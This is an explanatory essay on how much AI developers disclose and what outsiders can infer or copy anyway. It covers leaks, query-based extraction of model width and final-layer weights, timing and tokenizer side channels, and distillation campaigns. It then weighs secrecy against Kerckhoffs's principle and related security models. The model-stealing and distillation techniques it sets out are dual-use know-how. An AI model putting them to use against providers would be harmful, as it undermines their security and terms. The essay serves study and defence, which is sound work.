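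Publications mattered much more in this case than in Cylance's, because the Brown group had nothing else to work from, while Skylight's researchers had the detector itself. Withholding a description is most useful when outsiders have no product to examine and no other published design they could use instead.

### How to decide what to publish

If a company published nothing, other people could not check or build on its work, and customers would know less about what they were buying. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, weighs the benefits of publication against the risks. Sharing designs and findings can help everyone who uses machine learning, and reporting attacks responsibly is likely to improve security across the industry. But details of a model's performance, architecture and training data can also help an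 attacker.

The guidance's main example is transfer learning, in which a company adapts an existing "parent" model to its own task. The adapted model keeps many of the parent's properties. If the parent is public and attackers know which one the company used, they can build a surrogate from it, and attacks prepared on the surrogate are more likely to work on the company's model. A passing mention of the parent's name in a press release could therefore help them more than several pages about the training method. The NCSC recommends a risk assessment before a company confirms which public models or datasets it uses, but it doesn't advise against transfer learning, which saves money and time.

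The NCSC recommends reviewing other material before release. The reviewers should include machine learning practitioners, security staff, software developers and non-technical specialists, since each may notice a different risk. They should compare the proposed text with known attacks, such as those in ATLAS, and with the weaknesses of their own system. They should also consider how publication would benefit the organisation or the wider community, and whether different wording would do less harm. Research papers, open-source code, marketing material and privacy policies all need review, so the NCSC wants everyone who releases information to be trained, including non-technical staff.

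Reviewers also have to consider future uses, because a research model may become part of a product years after its details were published. Details leaked from a poorly secured research environment pose the same risk, since an attacker can use an early design to build a surrogate of the production version.

The guidance leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so two companies could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions. For a malware detector, though, the experiments on PDF files and Android malware suggest that reviewers should be strictest about the list of features.

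### What frontier developers stopped publishing

OpenAI still described its next large model, GPT-3, fairly fully. Its 2020 paper gave the model's size, architecture and mixture of training data, although the company did not release the weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) omits all of these details, as well as the hardware, training compute and training method. OpenAI said it withheld them because of competition and the safety implications of large models. It said it planned to share more with selected third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

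The report does not rank the two reasons, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more for the moment and that he expected safety to catch up as models became more capable. This was a change from 2019, when OpenAI had cited only the risk of misuse as its reason for holding back GPT-2.

OpenAI next withheld the reasoning of its o1 model, released in September 2024, which was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Users saw only a summary. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI listed user experience, competitive advantage and the monitoring of the model as its reasons. It argued that developers may be able to detect bad intentions in the reasoning if they let the model write freely, without training it to make the text presentable, and it did not want customers to see text produced under those conditions.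 The competitive concern is that a rival could use the full reasoning to train its own model, a practice known as distillation.

By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek displayed the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025 and released the weights. Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet the following month, but warned that attackers might study it to find ways round the model's safeguards. With its next generation of models, the company began to summarise long reasoning, saying this was to prevent misuse. Anthropic's argument is about security in the narrow sense, since it concerns attacks on the model itself, whereas OpenAI's argument about GPT-2 concerned the harm people could do with a model that worked as intended.

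Google DeepMind has restricted research papers as well as product details. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The researchers said the purpose was mainly commercial: the company didn't want to give competitors useful ideas or publish results that made its Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Some of the researchers had a personal stake, since scientists' careers depend on publications, but a six-month delay would fit the commercial purpose well, because six months is a long time in product competition, while a security weakness may remain useful to attackers for much longer.

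Commercial and security reasons can both justify withholding the same details, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which one was decisive. A company has an incentive to mention safety even when its main concern is a competitor. The two reasons can also overlap, since a thief who wants to build a rival model is both a commercial and a security problem.

### A measure of how much is missing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford University, scores developers on how much they disclose about their main models. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, out of 100. The indicators cover how the company built the model, what the model is like, and how people use it after release.

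In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The largest developers of frontier models scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

The fall in the average score somewhat overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are not fully comparable. The index also does not record why a company failed to disclose something, and a low score could come from secrecy, commercial caution or a lack of effort. Information about training data and computing would help a competitor or someone building a surrogate model, but it is harder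 to see how withholding the number of users protects a model. IBM discloses nearly everything on the list and remains in business, though it is not competing to build the most capable model.

### Accidental disclosures

Companies sometimes reveal technical details accidentally. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations, secret keys and information about the company's internal systems. That spring, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left a key in public code on GitHub. For about two months, anyone who found the key could have used it to query the company's private models.

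Anthropic had two such accidents in March 2026. Fortune reported that a setting in the company's content management system had left unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. Later that month, the company released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with a debugging file that let outsiders reconstruct about half a million lines of source code. Anthropic blamed human error both times. Neither accident exposed a model's weights, but outsiders could see from the source code how the tool instructs the model and controls what it may do.

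Configuration files have become more sensitive with the spread of AI agents, programs in which a language model uses other software on a person's behalf. An agent's files may contain its standing instructions, a list of its tools, and the passwords or keys for them. In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of control panels for one such agent, ClawdBot (since renamed OpenClaw), exposed on the internet. Some required no login, and a faulty setting let him bypass the login on others. He found keys to Anthropic, Telegram and Slack accounts in the configuration files, and the agent revealed its standing instructions when he asked. In April 2026, MITRE added the collection of exposed agent configurations to its catalogue of attack techniques.

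A publication review of the kind the NCSC recommends would not have caught most of these accidents, because nobody submitted the files for review. Automatic checks are more suitable. A content system can keep every upload private until someone chooses to publish it. A build system can include only files on an approved list, and a second person can inspect the finished package before release. Scanning software can look for keys in code and configuration files before the files leave a private repository. These checks are cheap, but they have to cover every way files reach the public, including employees' individual accounts and personal projects. A company can cancel a leaked key the same day, but it can do very little about source code or a design document that other people have copied.

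## What outsiders can work out from a deployed model

Even when a company publishes nothing about a model, its customers can see the model's answers. Those answers depend on the withheld details, so someone who collects enough answers can sometimes infer some of the details. Since 2024, researchers have used this method to measure the width of commercial language models and to estimate their size and the make-up of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic also accuse rivals of training competing models on the answers.

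### How outputs reveal a model's width

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each prompt, its layers calculate a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden width. Wider models usually have more parameters. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

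A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. The smallest of Meta's original Llama models has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so each prompt yields 32,000 scores that all derive from 4,096 numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this mismatch to measure the width of models they could only query.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 3). Three prompts might give these results:

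| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores for the five words (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −1, 8 |
| C | (3, −1) | 3, −1, 2, 7, −6 |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column can notice that C's scores are twice A's minus B's. For the last word, 2 × 1 − 8 = −6. A fourth prompt's scores would also be a combination of A's and B's, with different multipliers, because any pair of numbers is some combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3). However many prompts the outsider tries, only two of the lists of scores are independent. The number of independent lists is called the rank, and here it equals the width. In a model of width three, C's scores would almost certainly not have been a combination of A's and B's, and the rank would have stopped rising at three.

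The outsider also learns something about W. The scores for A and B, placed side by side, form a table with five rows and two columns. This table equals W multiplied by a two-by-two table of the hidden states. Because the hidden states are secret, the outsider knows W only up to multiplication by an unknown two-by-two table. Carlini and colleagues prove that this method cannot recover W exactly from a transformer, the standard design for language models.

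In practice, rounding errors make every list of scores slightly independent of the others, so the rank keeps rising as more lists are added. The researchers therefore calculated singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. For five of six open models, this gave the width to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the method gave 757 because the model has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

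### What it cost to measure commercial models

Commercial services did not return a full list of scores. OpenAI's API, which lets other programs query its models, gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Its "logit bias" setting let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to push four tokens at a time into the top five. They compared each one with the token that was already most likely, subtracted the bias they had added, and moved on to the next four. Getting the full list this way takes 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but an attacker who wants only the width needs scores for a number of tokens just slightly larger than the width.

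OpenAI gave permission for the researchers to try this on five models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

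OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, where it matched the real one almost perfectly after they allowed for the unknown multiplier.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the same weakness independently and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). From nearly 6,000 lists of scores, they found that the singular values of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could only make the measurement too high. The raw figure is about 13% above that guess, and the convention isn't strict, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. They also suggested that the model uses about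 7 billion parameters at a time, because most known models of that width do. That inference is weaker, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone check it.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers had withdrawn logit bias and gave at most the log-probability of the token the model produced.

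Ellis and colleagues showed that the rank argument still works with so little information, though badly. They used prompts made of unusual characters, such as Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols, after which a model may produce almost any token. They sent each prompt up to a million times, found a set of tokens that had appeared in response to every prompt in a large group, and looked for the drop in that smaller table. Across 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. A typical attack needed about 400 billion tokens, between 12 and 190 times as many as the 2024 method. At $0.25 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000.

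### Response times

Ellis and colleagues also estimated the number of layers from how long a model took to answer. If the prompt is very long and the answer is a single token, the response time is roughly

a constant × number of layers × width × (prompt length)² + a fixed delay.

The researchers measured the constant and the delay on models whose design they knew, then solved the equation for the number of layers in another model. They could then calculate an approximate parameter count from the width and the number of layers. Even when they supplied the correct width, their estimates of the layer and parameter counts were off by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and by much more for smaller ones. They ran all the models themselves, and none had more than 30 billion parameters. A commercial service that runs a larger model on unknown hardware would probably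 be harder to measure.

Timing can answer a yes-or-no question much more reliably. Many services use prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt so that the next prompt with the same beginning takes less time. This works only if the model processes each token without using the tokens after it, a design called "decoder-only". Nearly all chat models have this design, but embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for searching and comparing, may not. OpenAI had not disclosed the design of its embedding model text-embedding-3-small.

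In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) sent the model prompts of 5,000 random letters, then new prompts that each repeated the first 95% of an earlier one. They compared 250 response times for these partial matches with 250 for entirely new prompts. The model responded faster to the partial matches, so it must be decoder-only if it is a transformer. The researchers set their threshold so that chance alone would cause a false detection less than once in 100 million tests. Missed detections are more likely. The same test detected no caching at DeepSeek, which openly uses it.

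In autumn 2024 Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared at least one cache among all their customers, so one customer could in principle learn whether another had recently sent a particular prompt. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them, and OpenAI stopped the sharing. Ending the sharing protects customers' privacy but doesn't hide the model's design, because an attacker can run the design test from a single account.

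### Training data from the tokenizer

Many developers publish their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Most tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats these steps thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, which is effectively a ranking of the most common pairs in the developer's data.

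Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the order of a tokenizer's merges to work out the proportions of different kinds of text in its training data. Suppose "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times per 1,000 characters of English and 5 times per 1,000 characters of computer code, while a semicolon followed by a new line occurs 0 times in the English and 20 times in the code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as common as "th" in the whole sample, so code must have made up at least two-thirds of it. Each later merge adds similar constraints, and the researchers' program looks for the proportions that violate them least.

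Applied to commercial tokenizers, the method suggested that 63% of GPT-3.5's data was code and 39% of GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. For the first two generations of Claude, about which Anthropic had disclosed very little, the estimate was 57% code.

In tests on tokenizers with known data, the typical error of such estimates was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages. It rose to about 1.3 points for mixtures of different kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. It was about 1.7 points when the researchers had to use Wikipedia articles to estimate how common each pair was in web text. A bigger uncertainty is whether the developer trained the model on the same mixture as the tokenizer. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the first Llama model's training data, but the estimate from its tokenizer was 23%.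 Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta used different data for the model and the tokenizer.

A developer can prevent this leak by keeping the tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3, but customers then find it harder to predict their bills.

### Size from memorised facts

Outsiders can also estimate a model's size from its answers alone, without probabilities or timings. A model can't deduce a fact such as the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store it, and earlier research suggests that each parameter holds about two to four bits of factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested them on 93 open models with known parameter counts. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they were much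 better at reasoning, so progress in training does not invalidate the comparison.

Li's method has a 90% range of about a factor of three either way, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters means a range of about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Estimates based on a model's price and speed have a smaller error, but they depend on guesses about the developer's hardware. Li's method also underestimates the size of models that decline to answer when unsure. Claude Opus fell from 74% correct in version 4.6 to 62% in version 4.8, probably because it refused more questions and not because it had shrunk. Li concludes that several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open one, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

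In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) used passages from well-known texts in a similar way. The method can indicate which of two models is larger, but it gives only a minimum size for a single model. Both studies checked their methods on open models, but their results for closed models will remain unconfirmed unless the developers publish the true figures.

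### Distillation

An attacker may not need to know anything about a model's design to copy its abilities. To distil a model (the teacher), a developer writes a large number of prompts in areas where the teacher is strong, records its answers, and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades to guide further training. The student's weights need not resemble the teacher's, and the student's developer never has to discover how the teacher acquired its abilities.

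Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Most leading providers forbid customers to distil those models into competing products, so the dispute is about who has permission to use the technique.

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American research, CNN reported (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the allegations at that point.

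The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. CNN had asked all three companies for comment but printed no reply.

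In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of what it called the largest distillation campaign against it so far. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that the allegations were meant to hold back China's progress. Distillation is common, but that doesn't address the alleged use of disguised accounts to get round Anthropic's rules.

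In September 2026, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and Anthropic raised its own list to seven, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, counts 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba operation. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

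The numbers come from the accusers, and outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs. Anthropic says it identified the companies in its February report from internet addresses, account metadata, patterns of use and reports from industry partners, whom it did not name. Linking a fraudulent account to a particular company also takes more inference than counting its queries. The US government's advisory supports the general charge but does not confirm Anthropic's counts. It is also unclear how much the campaigns improved the accused companies' models. Anthropic has a political interest in the matter, because it has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China and presented the campaigns as an argument for them.

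Li's questions offer a weak independent test for distillation. Unrelated models hardly ever give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, so shared mistakes may be a sign that distillation took place. GPT-5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 both got 22 of the hardest questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to about seven of them. GPT-5 and Grok 4, both American, gave the same wrong answer to about eight out of 21. Li considers both samples too small to rule out an innocent explanation, such as shared training data.

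### Countermeasures and their cost to customers

Providers can defeat the 2024 attacks on the final layer by withdrawing logit bias, but customers use that setting to control what a model writes. Letting customers list forbidden tokens instead would preserve some of that control. Providers can also allow either logit bias or log-probabilities in a query but not both, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Withdrawing log-probabilities alone is not enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, which reveals how far the token's original score was below the top score. Adding random noise to the scores hinders the attack but also makes them less useful to everyone else.

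Carlini and colleagues suggest that the developer add extra columns to the final layer and feed them random noise, so that the model appears wider than it is. Customers would hardly notice the change. They made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide this way. Finlayson and colleagues doubt that providers need to do anything. They argue that a competitor gains little from knowing the width, while customers can use the same measurements to detect when a provider changes a model without telling them.

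To keep outsiders from detecting caching, a provider can turn it off, which makes its service slower and more expensive to run. It can instead keep caching and delay the faster answers until they take as long as the others. Customers then lose the extra speed, but the provider still saves computation.

Distillation is much harder to prevent, because providers cannot withhold the answers. They can withhold some useful material by showing only a summary of a model's reasoning, but Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning anyway. Rate limits don't help much against a large group of accounts. In the February figures, 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a small business could easily exceed. A limit low enough to stop the copying would also stop many legitimate customers.

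Monitoring looks more promising. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* describes a single network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed its queries with ordinary requests. The queries still stood out because they were numerous, repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. But a customer who sorts thousands of legal documents or tests a new product may also send many similar requests, so a provider that blocks accounts automatically will sometimes block honest customers. Stricter identity checks would burden honest customers too. According to ClawBeat, the copiers also used stolen access keys and bought transcripts from resellers, which identity checks at sign-up would not catch.

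### What a deployed model keeps secret

The exact weights of a large language model are still safe from people who can only query it. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer, up to an unknown multiplier, and saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, because the calculations there are not simple multiplications. Smaller models are more exposed, and earlier researchers had recovered entire small neural networks through queries.

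Competitors can probably work out a language model's size to within a factor of three or so, and the languages in its training data if the tokenizer is public. Customers can sometimes recover individual training examples. Keeping the exact parameter count secret gives little protection, because a rival who learns it still cannot build the model.

None of these methods reveals how a developer filtered and ordered the training data or rewarded good answers. Distillation lets a rival benefit from these techniques without learning them, but the rival has to repeat the copying for each new model. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of the release.

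## Whether secrecy is a sound defence

Outsiders can infer some of what a company withholds, and leaks or reverse engineering may reveal more. A company that relies on secrecy therefore needs to know how secure its system would be once those details are known. "Security through obscurity", usually a criticism, means relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. The objection to it predates computers and is narrower than the phrase suggests.

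### Kerckhoffs's principle and open design

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. Two of them, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, are that the system can fall into enemy hands without inconvenience and that its users can change the key at will. Cryptographers derive Kerckhoffs's principle from these: a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many soldiers have to learn how an army's cipher works. When the enemy captures one of them, the army can change the key overnight, but it can't invent a new cipher every time.

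Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and called it "open design". They wrote that security mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect (reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Friday Star Wars*, 2005). Many reviewers can then examine a mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it themselves.

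*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two further reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage. If they choose keys at random, they can also calculate how hard a key will be to guess, which nobody can do for a design. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, so an attacker who tried a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find the right one.

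Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the secrets a defence depends on, not to the information it protects. A company that encrypts its model weights with a published method follows the principle, because the weights are the protected information, like the message in ordinary encryption. The company departs from the principle if it relies on keeping the weights secret to stop people from fooling the model.

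### What could serve as the key

Papernot (2018) argues in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that keeping a model's design secret adds little security. An insider may leak the model, someone may recover it from a device, or attackers may use a surrogate model instead.

Although a model's secret weights are hard to guess exactly, an attacker can succeed with approximate ones. In the two-feature malware detector described earlier, an attacker who used weights of 3 and 4 instead of 4 and 3 still lowered the score 96% as much as one with the real weights. With a good cipher, by contrast, a key that is wrong in one digit produces gibberish. Replacing stolen weights is also less effective than replacing a stolen key, because a model retrained on the same data will probably share many of its predecessor's mistakes, so some old attacks will keep working. Retraining a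 large language model is expensive as well.

The scrambling key in Gmail's file-type classifier is a better candidate. It is short and random, and a surrogate trained under a different key is much less useful to an attacker. Changing it still means retraining the model, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. A defender can also draw random numbers for each input, for instance to decide how to crop an image before classifying it. An attacker can't steal these numbers in advance, but later tests of such defences showed that they may not need to. The passwords and keys that control access to a model fit the principle best, because a company can replace them within minutes.

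### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if its design is disclosed, but it doesn't follow that disclosure makes the system safer. Supporters of open-source software often claim that it does, arguing that more people can find and fix flaws in code they can read. Opponents reply that attackers can read the code too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out.

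His argument starts with a model of how software becomes more reliable. Suppose a bug causes a failure in a fraction ε of random tests. The chance that it remains undetected after t tests is about e^(−εt), so frequent bugs disappear early and rare ones linger. In a large, well-tested program, the number of bugs with failure rates near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. This means that about as many bugs cause a failure once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as once in 10,000 to 100,000. To get the overall failure rate, one multiplies the number of bugs at each ε by ε and by the chance that they are still there, then adds up the results:

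E(t) ≈ ∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t

K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the amount of testing therefore halves the failure rate.

Suppose K is 5 and the defenders run 10,000 tests with access to the source code. The failure rate falls to 5/10,000, so an attacker who also has the code has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a flaw with each attempt. Now suppose nobody has the code, which makes bugs harder to find by a factor of four, which Anderson calls λ. The defenders' 10,000 tests are then only as effective as 2,500 tests with the code, so more bugs remain. An attacker with the code would now succeed once in 500 attempts, but one without it needs four times as many, so λ cancels out and the chance is again 1 in 2,000.

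The same arithmetic shows what happens when only one side has the code.

| Who has the source code | Useful tests by the defenders | Attacker's chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Nobody | 2,500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Defenders only | 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Attackers only | 2,500 | 1 in 500 |

Secrecy helps when defenders test with full access and attackers don't have it. It does the most harm when the owner keeps the code from its own testers and an attacker then steals it. Anderson doubted that software companies would keep the advantage in the third row for long, because a few dozen employees may test a product with the source code, but tens of thousands of users then test it without the code, and their testing soon outweighs the employees' testing. A developer of machine learning models that does nearly all its own testing could keep the advantage for longer.

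Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, complained that many readers took the result to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. His 2002 paper gives several reasons why one side may gain more in practice. For example, companies often don't act on bug reports until someone threatens to publish them. His group once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

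### Adversarial inputs are not separate bugs

Anderson's model assumes that testers remove every bug they find and that nobody introduces new ones. This is a reasonable approximation for software, where a programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but there is no such line to correct when an input fools a classifier. In the two-feature detector, the altered program that scored zero got through, and so would any other malicious program that scores zero or less. The owner can add one of these programs to the training data and retrain, but this only moves the boundary between blocked and allowed programs. Other malicious programs may still get through, and the detector may start to block harmless ones. When PDFrate's developers retrained their detector on one kind of altered file, it still missed over 90% of the files altered in another way.

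Anderson describes a case closer to machine learning, in which a program has a million bugs and each causes a failure once in a billion hours. The program as a whole fails about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker will find a bug in about that time. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found the attacker's bug. A classifier with thousands of features may have far more than a million inputs that fool it.

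In the extreme case, where fixing individual inputs achieves nothing, the failure rate stays the same however long the defenders test, so the factor λ no longer cancels. Secrecy makes the attacker's search λ times longer and doesn't harm the defenders, because their testing wasn't improving the model anyway. On this narrow calculation, the case for secrecy is stronger in machine learning than in ordinary software. But secrecy only delays the attacker, the owner can't measure the delay in advance, and an attacker who finds a working input may be able to keep using it for a long time.

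### When disclosure helps

Anderson compares fully open and fully closed systems, but an organisation usually has to decide about one detail at a time. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, separates how much a disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
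| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: publication makes little difference | Military: keep secret |

Swire, a legal scholar, argues that computer security specialists reject secrecy while armies depend on it mainly because their attackers differ in how often they can try. A hidden minefield works well against the first soldiers to cross it. Attackers can easily test a firewall or a copy of mass-market software as many times as they like, and they learn something from each attempt. A classifier that answers anyone's queries is like the firewall in this respect, though its owner can make it slightly more like the minefield by limiting queries and watching for suspicious ones.

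Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to AI research. They responded to the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed arguments from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software vendor before publishing a flaw. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown University researchers who replicated the model, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

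Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that lessons from software security apply to AI. A programmer can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and installs automatically on customers' computers. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no patch can remove. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with the false alarms.

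Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers could discover for themselves and whether they have the skill to use what they read. Publication helps moderately skilled attackers most, because beginners can't apply the research and leading experts don't need it. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders already know about the problem, whether a solution exists, and how much it would cost to spread. Researchers often say that someone else would soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as an excuse. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

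One paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases. This conclusion covers only security, not the other benefits of science. It also rests mainly on examples of people using AI to harm others, so it applies less directly to attacks on a model.

### A malware detector's feature list

The list of features that a malware detector uses is a useful test of both frameworks. In Swire's terms, how much publishing the list would help attackers depends on where the product computes the features. If it computes them on customers' computers, as Cylance's detector does, a capable attacker can probably extract the list already. If it computes them on the vendor's servers, publication could help attackers a great deal, as Suciu and colleagues' poisoning tests on an Android malware detector suggest.

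Publishing the list of features would also help the defence, because outside researchers might notice ones that are easy to manipulate, such as Cylance's strings of text. But only the vendor can change the detector, so customers could do nothing with the list. The vendor could get most of the benefit by showing the list to a few testers under a confidentiality agreement, which is Swire's information-sharing case.

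Shevlane and Dafoe's questions lead to a similar conclusion here. An amateur would struggle to turn a list of thousands of features into a working attack, and an intelligence service could probably obtain the list anyway, so competent criminals would gain most from its publication. Although the list was compiled for defence, attackers could also use it to work out what to change. However, the vendor can fix a weakness centrally and issue an update, so outside advice would be more useful than in the case of the imitated voice. Their question about the whole field raises a drawback of secrecy that a single vendor might ignore. If every vendor withheld its features, independent researchers would have to study detectors unlike those people use.

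A vendor that computes features on its own servers has good reason to keep the list of features from the public, but not from its testers. If the vendor computes them on customers' computers instead, it gains little from secrecy and should design the detector as if the list were public.

### Testing against attackers who know the defence

Outside testers of machine learning often find that a whole method of defence may not work, rather than finding a single bug. Correcting individual inputs achieves little, but the owner can choose another method. However, the testers have to attack the method as its best-informed opponent would.

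*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, defines security relative to the attacker's access. An insider who can read a network's intrusion detection model is strictly stronger than an outsider who sees only the traffic, because the insider can do everything the outsider can and more. A defence that stops the insider should therefore also stop the outsider, but one shown to work only against the outsider may still fail against the insider.

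In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven worked by making gradients useless for an attack, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. Their attackers knew the architecture, the weights and the defence, but not the random numbers that some defences drew for each input.

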